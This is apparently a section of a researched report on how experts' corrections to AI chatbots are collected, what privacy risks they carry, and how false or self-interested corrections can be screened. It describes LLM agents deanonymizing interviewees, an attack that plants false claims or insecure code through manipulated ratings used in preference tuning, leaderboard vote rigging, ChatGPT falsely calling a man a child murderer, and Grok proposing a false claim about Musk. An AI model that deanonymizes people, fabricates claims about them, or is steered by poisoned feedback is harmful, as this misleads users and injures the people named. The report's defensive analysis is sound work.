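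*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports a second attempt on the same data. The system correctly identified nine of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, named the wrong person for two, and named no one for the other 22. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, then searched all 1,250 interviews and found matches that held up under repeated checks for 43 of them (3.4%).

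None of these studies could confirm the interviewees' identities, so they could not measure how many people the models had missed. Wen and Li therefore generated 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. Of the 15 combinations of models and settings they tested, the best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of the people even without web search, apparently from what they had learned in training.

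The models' confidence ratings also helped separate correct guesses from wrong ones. For the six strongest combinations that used search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked high-confidence. Someone with a large file of corrections could therefore discard the less confident guesses and still identify many of the writers.

The people in the artificial interviews had all publicised themselves, so the 48% figure is probably too high for experts in general. The 3.4% figure may be too low, because it includes only matches that the researchers could verify. Interviewees in the artificial set each gave about 800 words of answers. A typical correction is far shorter, but the conversation around it may be longer than that.

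Wrong guesses can do harm too. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer, and in 82% of those cases it named a specific wrong person. If the epilepsy specialist's correction criticised a hospital, a colleague in the same region might get the blame.

Developers don't normally publish users' corrections, but staff and contractors may read them, hackers may steal them and courts may demand them. Some of the scientists in Li's study had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. Experts may say similar things to a chatbot, especially if they don't expect anyone else to read the conversation.

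### Patients, clients and employers

Experts can accept these risks for themselves, but often not for the people they mention. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 will affect about five people in a region of 500,000. If a doctor names the disease and the region and adds the patient's sex and approximate age, a neighbour may be able to identify the patient.

In the United States, federal health privacy rules allow a hospital to share a record without the patient's permission after removing 18 types of identifier, including exact dates and most locations smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify the patient. The American Bar Association's model rule on confidentiality, which most states have adopted in some form, covers all information relating to a client's case, including details that could lead someone else to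 protected information. A lawyer may discuss a hypothetical case if listeners are unlikely to work out who the client is.

These rules still allow many useful corrections. The tax lawyer can report that calendar-year partnerships must file by March 15, because this is a general rule and reveals nothing about a client. It is riskier to report an error about a partnership that dissolved in August and had a foreign partner, particularly if the lawyer practises in a small town. The lawyer also has to consider the rest of the conversation. A letter pasted an hour earlier may name the client, and rating a response could send that letter to reviewers who would otherwise never see it.

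Employers also have secrets, such as unpublished results and product plans. Under OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, organisations that share data confirm that they have the necessary permissions, and OpenAI asks them to leave out confidential information. That request is reasonable for someone writing a new report, but it comes too late for someone rating an answer in a conversation that already contains confidential information.

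Regulators have begun to focus on people who never used the AI system. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that AI agents could read through users' accounts. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the other people in those exchanges probably would not know that an agent had access to their messages. The Commission considers such training a breach of EU data protection law and obtained commitments that it will not happen. The statement does not address messages that users paste into a chat themselves, although the senders are just as unlikely to know about it.

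### What a rating sends to the developer

Users who rate an answer can share much more than their opinion of it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in August 2026, the company may train on the entire conversation if a user rates an answer, even if that user has opted out of training. Google also collects data from people who send feedback after turning off the setting that saves their activity. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying answers, updated in July 2026, it collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps.

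The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* covers consumer accounts. When someone rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. Unlike Google, Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services unless someone has copied it into the chat. A separate version for business customers, also from August 2026, makes ratings an exception to Anthropic's default of not training on their data.

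Microsoft collects less by default in its 365 Copilot products. Pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button opens a form, and submitting the form sends the prompt and the response. Microsoft asks permission before collecting the chat history or files, and lets the user preview them where possible.

| Product | What feedback sends | If the user has opted out of training | How long the company keeps it | Business accounts |
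|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The whole conversation | OpenAI may still train on it | No fixed period given | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Claude | The whole conversation | No exception given for people who opted out | Up to 5 years | No training by default, but ratings may be used; owners can switch them off |
| Gemini | Up to 24 hours of chats when activity saving is off | Google may still train on it | Up to 3 years | Separate terms |
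| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The prompt and response; more with permission | Not stated; Microsoft uses feedback only to improve Copilot | No fixed period given | Administrators can limit, view and delete feedback |

Business terms can also differ between products from the same company. In its research tool Gemini Notebook, Google exempts Workspace customers' data from human review and model training even when they rate an answer, according to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*.

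Business accounts protect users' privacy from the developer better than from their employers. Microsoft, for example, lets a customer's administrators see who sent feedback and most of the content attached to it. A doctor may hesitate to report an error in a tool the hospital has just bought if the hospital can read the report.

These terms discourage experts from reporting errors. Doctors and lawyers have good reasons to opt out of training, but reporting one wrong date to OpenAI or Google can undo that choice for an entire conversation or more. A careful lawyer will not report the error, so the developer will receive neither the report nor the client's letter.

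Someone who regrets a report may be unable to withdraw it fully. Once a person has reviewed a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, deleting a conversation does not remove material that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account to improve its models.

### People who correct statements about themselves

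Some users are experts on facts about their own lives, as when Adam Kalai knew that a chatbot had his birthday wrong. In the EU, Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right to have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected, and Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) explain in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* that the person must provide objectively verifiable evidence that the replacement is right. For a birthday, a birth certificate easily meets this standard.

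The Austrian digital rights group noyb has tested these rules in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the data, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). It could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

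The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with Norway's regulator in March 2025, involved a much more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely said he had murdered two of his sons. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* adds that the answer got the boys' age gap roughly right, which may have made the story more believable to people who knew the family. OpenAI replied that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT.

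Both complaints are now with the Irish regulator, and noyb has not reported a decision in either. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* says the birthday case was transferred to the regulator's complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and still listed it as pending that December. noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

The regulator may first have to decide whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the story about Holmen as fact.

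European regulators have criticised ChatGPT's accuracy but have had little success in enforcing the law. In 2024, an EU task force found that OpenAI's measures were not enough to comply with the accuracy principle, as Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* reports. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million that year for other alleged breaches, including insufficient transparency and training without an adequate legal basis. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period of ChatGPT's launch.

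OpenAI now accepts requests to remove personal information from ChatGPT's answers. Its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for proof of identity, links to the relevant chats, and detailed reasons. The company says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", so the person needs good evidence. Such evidence is harder to find for someone in Holmen's position than for someone whose birthday ChatGPT gets wrong, because few documents prove that a crime never happened. In either case, the person has to give OpenAI more personal information to correct what ChatGPT says about them.

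Even a successful request may not produce a correct answer. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), if OpenAI could not correct an error in its older models, it added the person's details to a blocklist that kept them out of answers. It can now also block single facts about public figures, and it can prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about the person. If ChatGPT wrongly said that a surgeon had lost their licence, blocking the surgeon's name would remove the false claim, but also the true information that patients need to find them.

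Web search can hide an error without removing its cause. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, and noyb attributes this change to the chatbot looking up his name online. The group suspects that the data behind the story is still in the training material. If so, the error might return when search is off.

### What removing names achieves

The most familiar safeguard is to remove names from a correction before anyone reads it. Wen and Li tested this and several stronger measures on 143 artificial interviews. At least one of 12 combinations of models and settings had already identified the person in each interview. The table shows how often, on average, the 12 combinations named the right person.

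| Change to the interview | Share of text changed | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Identifying passages paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Identifying passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The averages make masking look safer than it is, because an attacker can try several models. After Wen and Li masked the names, at least one combination still identified 85.3% of the people. A job, a project and a few dates can be enough to identify someone in a text without names.

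Replacing details with false ones gave the lowest average, but it would ruin many corrections. If software changed the end of the partnership's tax year from December to June, the lawyer's March deadline would become wrong. Paraphrasing can also lose a condition that makes a statement true. Removing the identifying passages is safer for accuracy because the reviewer can at least see that something is missing. Wen and Li trained a small model to find these passages, and a developer could run a similar model on reports before reviewers see them.

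### Sending less and asking separately

A developer can avoid much of the problem by not collecting the conversation. The lawyer could send the disputed sentence with a statement that makes sense on its own, such as "A partnership that uses the calendar year must file by March 15." A doctor could report a general fact about a drug without describing the patient who prompted the question. The report form should show exactly what it will send and let the expert delete parts of it.

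The developer would then be unable to rerun the original prompt or see whether an earlier message had caused the error. It could write a new test question from the statement, but the question might not reproduce the error. For errors that depend on a long conversation, the developer could ask for more context and explain why.

Consent to testing should be separate from consent to training, because the risks differ. A developer can delete a conversation from a test set, but OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that making a model unlearn specific personal information is not currently feasible. Yet a business customer who shares data under OpenAI's current terms allows both uses at once.

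Separate consent would reduce the amount of training data and could also distort it. Suppose 80% of programmers but only 20% of lawyers allow training on their corrections. From 500 confirmed corrections in each field, the developer could train on 400 about programming and 100 about law. If it used the rest as its test set, that set would be mostly about law. The developer should therefore draw the test set at random from all the corrections it is allowed to use for testing, and report results for each field.

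### Keeping credentials apart

Verifying an expert's credentials creates another sensitive record, which may include a licence number and an employer. The developer can store this record separately and give the expert a code. A reviewer would then see only the code, a broad label such as "verified tax lawyer", and how often the person's past corrections were right.

The label has to be broad, since "epilepsy specialist in the northern region" would make the expert identifiable. A broad label makes it harder to send a question to the right reviewer, and a reviewer who needs more information has to contact the expert through whoever holds the key. Separate storage also doesn't help if the correction itself reveals who wrote it. Someone at the company still has to be able to connect the two records, so a thief or a court could too.

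### Counting without exposing anyone

Analysts need only totals to find out which fields have the most errors. The developer could give them counts by field and type of error, and leave out any group with fewer than, say, ten reports. That would protect the epilepsy specialist, but it would also hide the small fields and languages for which there are already few reports.

Totals can still reveal individuals. If a table shows 14 reports from one hospital in June, and 13 after a doctor asks for their data to be deleted, a colleague who knows about the request can tell that the doctor had sent a report. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total, so that nobody can be confident whether a particular person's data is in it. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Including one person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any published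 result by at most *e*^ε.

With ε = 0.5, that limit is about 1.65. If each person can add only one report to a count, the standard method adds noise that changes the count by at most about 6 in 95% of cases. A total of 1,000 programming reports would barely change, but 14 tax reports could plausibly appear as anything from 8 to 20. Repeated publication weakens the guarantee, so if the same expert could appear in twelve monthly totals, the overall limit would rise from 1.65 to about 400.

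Differential privacy is much less suitable for repairing individual errors, because it deliberately makes it difficult for a model to learn a fact from a single person. A developer can train a model this way by limiting how much each example changes it and adding noise. But when only one lawyer has reported that the model gives the wrong deadline, the developer wants that one report to change the model's answer.

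### Deleting the report after confirming the fact

The developer often needs the expert's report only until it finds a public source. Once a reviewer confirms the March deadline in the Internal Revenue Code, the developer can keep the rule, its source and the date, and write its own question for testing or training. It can then delete the lawyer's conversation and keep only a record that the person with that code number made a correct report.

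After deletion, nobody can check whether the reviewer misunderstood the lawyer or find the cause of a similar error. The developer could wait 90 days before deleting, which would leave time for second reviews and appeals but be far shorter than the three to five years that Google and Anthropic allow themselves. It could keep rejected reports somewhat longer, with the personal details removed, in case a change in the law makes one of them right.

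The doctor's unpublished trial is harder to handle because no public source can replace the report. The developer could leave the claim out of training until the trial is published, then ask the doctor to report it again. Users might keep receiving the wrong advice in the meantime, so if the error is dangerous, the developer should ask whether the doctor's team will let an independent specialist see the results in confidence.

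## False and self-interested corrections

A developer that keeps little information about who sent a correction also knows little about why they sent it. Most people who report an error probably believe what they write. Others may want the model to repeat something false, or may report only the errors that hurt them.

### Who might send a bad correction

The table gives an invented example for each motive. The last row shows an honest mistake, which can look exactly like the others when a user submits it.

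| Sender | Possible report | Why it is hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| A company | A maker of tax software objects to the true statement that its product can't file partnership returns | The company knows the product better than any reviewer |
| A political campaign | Volunteers with many accounts object to an accurate summary of a candidate's votes | The reports look like independent agreement |
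| One camp in a professional dispute | Lawyers who consider an expense deductible report the opposing view as an error | They are real experts and believe what they say |
| A prankster | Someone recommends proving bread at 70°C, which would kill the yeast | The sender has no visible interest in the subject |
| Someone after a reward | A language model writes fifty reports with plausible sources | Each report costs almost nothing to produce |
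| An honest expert who is wrong | A lawyer who learned the old rule objects to the March deadline | The report is sincere, detailed and partly right about the past |

The reviewer has to check the claim whatever the sender's motive, but the motive matters more when deciding how to respond. The developer should explain the error to the mistaken lawyer and invite further reports, but should close the accounts behind a campaign. A single report seldom shows whether the sender is mistaken or part of a campaign, so it is safer to judge senders on a series of reports.

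A self-interested correction can still be true. In January 2026, the journalist Charlie Savage complained about his entry in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model. The entry described articles and controversies that had never existed. Readers can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to accept them. Savage (2026) recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that a volunteer asked Grok to correct the entry, citing a blog post Savage had written about the errors. Grok rejected the request, partly because it was vague and partly because the only evidence came from the subject of the entry.

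The volunteer then tried again, challenging only the claim that Savage had quoted selectively from a plea agreement in an article of 30 July 2020. The agreement did not exist until 19 August, so this time she added a Justice Department press release about the plea. Grok deleted the claim and accepted as reliable the blog post it had dismissed before. Its initial caution about self-published evidence was reasonable, but it had left a false statement about a real person in place.

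### Planting a claim through ratings alone

Someone may be able to change a model's answers without using a report form. In *LLM Hypnosis*, researchers at MIT and IBM (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could teach a model a false claim just by writing prompts and rating the answers. The attacker could not edit an answer or touch the training data directly. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback and used them to preference-tune two openly available models with about 7 billion parameters each.

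In the main experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were manipulated. The model chose a false claim about an imaginary animal in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

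Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 manipulated examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. This is a concern for fields that produce few reports. In the earlier invented example, a million answers about tax led to only 73 correct reports, so 100 false ones would outnumber them.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. On the imaginary animals and the financial news, the model kept giving its original answers after training on up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were manipulated. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them manipulated, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. A second common training method also produced smaller effects, 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open answers.

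Insecure code was an exception. The model wrote it in 60% of its solutions after training in which only 10% of the feedback was manipulated. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already tends to do is easier than introducing a new idea. If so, an attacker would have more success promoting the old April deadline, which still appears on many web pages, than an invented animal. Honest but mistaken business owners could have the same effect if they all rated the old date highly.

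These results do not show that the attack would work on a commercial product. The models were small, the researchers simulated the collection of feedback, and companies may filter ratings in ways that outsiders cannot see. But some companies train on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before the sycophancy episode, so the attack is worth testing on larger models.

### What rewards attract

Suppose a developer pays $100 for each confirmed correction, and its reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of made-up ones. A made-up report then earns $5 on average. If a language model can write one for a few cents, sending made-up reports is profitable unless each rejection costs the sender more than about $5 (0.05 × $100 / 0.95). Usually a rejected sender loses nothing, or at worst a free account.

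A thousand of these reports would earn their sender $5,000. Reviewing them at fifteen minutes each would take 250 hours, and reviewers would confirm 50 false statements as corrections. If honest users supplied 100 confirmed corrections over the same period, a third of all confirmed corrections would be false.

Software projects that pay for reports of security flaws have already had this problem. The curl project, whose data-transfer software runs on billions of devices, used to offer between $500 and $10,000 per flaw. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) gives lead developer Daniel Stenberg's estimate that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from one in six to one in 20 or 30. One convincing report about a function that did not exist in curl included a faked debugging session. Stenberg also thought senders labelled every report critical because of the top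 reward.

He tried several remedies. A form required people to declare any use of AI, but after three or four had done so, people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Early in 2026 curl ended the rewards, but the first data suggested that this might not make much difference.

Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that junk was no longer a problem after curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he said that by May reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and their quality was "way higher than ever before". The team now struggled with the number of credible reports. The rewards ended, curl changed platforms twice and AI tools got better, all within a few months, so it is hard to tell which of these changes improved the reports.

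In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products through its reward programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that the pause is temporary and that Google had warned in March about a surge of reports that included hallucinated bugs. Factual corrections could be harder to handle than software flaws, because a reviewer can't check a claim about how bakers work by running code.

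One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each real flaw. Someone submitting made-up reports with a 5% chance of success would then lose an average of $9 per report. If reviewers always reach the right verdict, a specialist whose objections are right 76% of the time would gain about $5 per report. But as the model improves, a smaller share of the specialist's objections are right. At the 38% given earlier for a model with a 1% error rate, the same specialist would lose $2.40 per report, so the fee would drive away honest experts.

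It would also do little to stop a company with more at stake. If removing a true but damaging statement were worth $50,000 in sales, even a 1% chance of success would be worth $500.

### Public rankings

Companies also have a commercial interest in how AI models rank on LMArena, where users vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simulated manipulation using about 100,000 past votes. Fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes were enough to lift many of the models by two or three places. Votes on pairs that did not include the favoured model also helped, because they could lower its rivals' scores.

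Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs to change a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. The number needed also depends on how close the models' scores are. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), hundreds of new votes improved a model's rank in a dataset of about 1.7 million. Researchers ran all of these attacks on copies of old data. The site's operators knew of no real attempt as of January 2025, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025).

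In one of Fleisig and colleagues' attacks, the attacker asked questions in a language in which the favoured model did well, and honestly voted for the better answer each time. Questions in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th.

A company could use true corrections in the same way. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 errors about a product, and ten make it look better than it is while ten make it look worse. The manufacturer reports the ten damaging errors with excellent evidence, and the developer fixes them all. The chatbot now makes half as many errors, but all ten favour the manufacturer. The developer cannot detect this bias by checking each report, because every report is correct, but could detect it by auditing randomly chosen answers about the product.

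A public ranking of the people who send corrections would also lead some of them to look for errors that are quick to find, or to split one correction into five, to raise their rank. A specialist who spends a day on a single important error would come near the bottom.

### Credentials

If developers give more weight to experts, people will have a reason to pose as experts. Essjay, a prominent Wikipedia editor who had claimed to be a professor of theology, turned out in 2007 to be a 24-year-old without an advanced degree. He had cited his supposed credentials in a dispute over an article. An unchecked title may persuade a model grader even more, since Mammen and colleagues found that models yield more to a wrong answer when its supporter claims a higher rank.

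Checking licences would stop people from claiming credentials they don't have, but not from misusing real ones. A verified tax lawyer might object to a statement about medicines, or report a client's preferred reading of the tax code as the only correct one. The developer should give weight to a credential only for reports in the relevant field, and should ask who is paying for the work.

### Suggested edits on Grokipedia

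Grokipedia gives some idea of what happens when a model accepts corrections from the public. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compares 845 pages that were edited on both sites in late 2025. Wikipedia's editors concentrated on people in the news, and Grokipedia's users on Musk and his companies, political figures such as Vladimir Putin, and long-running disputes over subjects such as COVID-19 and climate change. Many people would like an encyclopedia to take their side on these subjects, though an interest in them is not evidence of bad faith.

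Grok accepted 70% of human suggestions and two-thirds of its own, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). These figures don't measure how many of the accepted changes were right. At least one false suggestion came from Grok itself, which proposed adding that Musk had never been mentioned in the Epstein files, a day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times.

In August, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits to Grokipedia. The site's logs contained genuine corrections alongside spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries politically. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human suggestions, and the most prolific sent more than 8,000. DiResta and Robertson describe these users as committed to improving the site, but a simple filter for unusual activity might mistake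 them for a campaign.

### Defences and their side effects

The most important defence is to keep unconfirmed reports out of training. This would slow some repairs, but a false claim would have to get past a reviewer before it could affect the model. The rule has to cover ratings too, because Hillel and colleagues changed what a model stated as fact through preference tuning. A developer that wants to use ratings to improve tone could restrict them to pairs of answers that make the same factual claims. It could also keep a list of claims that somebody would profit from changing, and test the model on them before and after each update.

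Requiring evidence makes false reports harder to make, at least if someone checks the sources. But as Savage found, there is rarely a document proving that something never happened. A reviewer can instead look for a detail that conflicts with the claim, such as the date of the plea agreement.

Limits on each account help only if new accounts are hard to get. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* breaks an attacker's cost into three parts:

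total cost = accounts needed × cost per account + actions × cost per action + preparation

Without defences, the attack on the leaderboard would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. If a developer allows five corrections per account, someone who wants to send 100 false ones needs 20 accounts, which would cost $40 at $2 each. Requiring a phone number would raise the price, but the same paper warns that people may behave differently once they have to log in. Identity checks also conflict with the anonymity that some experts need.

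A limit of five would block a panel member with 40 good corrections, so the developer could raise it for people with a good record. Similarly, on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can suggest edits to other people's posts, and two approvals are generally enough to apply them. Users with more points can edit without review, as *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) explains. A patient attacker could earn trust with true corrections and then abuse it, so the developer should still check some reports from trusted users.

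Random re-checks can expose false corrections, though they are much better at catching campaigns than isolated lies. If the developer re-examines a tenth of all confirmed corrections, someone with 20 false ones among them has an 88% chance of having at least one selected (1 − 0.9²⁰), while someone with one has a 10% chance. Re-checks also take up specialists' time.

For disputes between camps, the developer could look for agreement among people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes uses this principle to decide which notes to show under posts. Suppose 100 lawyers from one camp and 20 from another vote on whether a statement about deductible expenses is an error, and 90 from the larger camp and two from the smaller vote yes. A simple count gives 77% in favour, but the average of the two camps' rates is 50%, so the larger camp can't win by numbers alone. The method needs many voters with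 a known voting history, and an obscure filing rule will never attract enough of them. It can also block a true statement that one camp refuses to accept.

Asking people to declare their interests is easy, but curl's form shows how quickly they learn to hide what counts against them. A developer that downgrades every report with a declared interest will penalise honesty. It could instead use the declaration to decide what to check, for example by looking for a source that the company involved did not write. It could also count an undeclared interest more heavily against the sender than a declared one.

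A delay before a correction takes effect gives reviewers time to notice a burst of similar reports, and makes pranks less satisfying. But the delay can also make a good correction useless. If the tax lawyer reports on 20 February that the model gives the wrong deadline, and the developer waits 30 days, the right date will appear a week after the returns were due. The developer could shorten the delay for urgent reports, or have the model send users to an official source in the meantime.

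### When the lone specialist is right

Several of these defences disadvantage someone who is the only person to report an error. If the developer acts only on corrections that three accounts have sent, a campaign can meet that requirement in a minute, while the lawyer who spots the wrong partnership deadline may wait years for two colleagues to report the same mistake.

Filters for unusual behaviour have a similar weakness. In the leaderboard simulations, the operators could identify attackers who voted randomly on other models, but not those who copied the public ranking. A specialist who contradicts a common misconception will also look unusual, and has no reason to hide this by agreeing with everyone else.

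Combining filters can make matters worse. Suppose a report must cite a public source, match a report from another user, and come from an account with a good record. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the three filters work independently.

| Filter | Lone specialist who is right | Campaign with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public source | 70% pass | 10% pass |
| Matching report | 20% pass | 100% pass |
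| Good record | 50% pass | 50% pass |
| All three | 7% | 5% |
| Source and record only | 35% | 5% |

With all three filters, the specialist is only slightly more likely than the campaign to get a claim through. Without the requirement for a matching report, the specialist is seven times as likely as the campaign to succeed, and the number of false claims that get through does not rise. The developer should therefore test its filters on reports it already knows to be right or wrong, and drop any filter that mainly measures popularity. It can still use matching reports to decide what to check first.

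A report that fails a filter should go to a slower queue for human review, and the sender should be able to appeal. A reviewer who has not seen the first decision can hear the appeal if the sender offers new evidence or points to a specific mistake. Without that condition, dishonest senders could keep rewording the same claim until somebody accepted it. Savage eventually got Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims in his entry, but a persistent liar might also succeed with a model that accepts or rejects corrections in minutes.

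An appeal does little good if nobody answers it. Grokipedia stopped processing suggestions around 24 April 2026 without telling its users, and DiResta and Robertson found 13,002 still waiting in August. Its log also listed some earlier suggestions as rejected even though the articles seemed to include their changes. The site has since started updating entries again, according to Monakhova's Russian-language report *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. Developers should tell senders the date by which they will get a decision, and keep a record that later product changes cannot alter.

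Some specialists who are right will lose their appeals because the reviewers share the misconception or the evidence is not yet public. The developer should reopen the case if another specialist independently sends the same correction.
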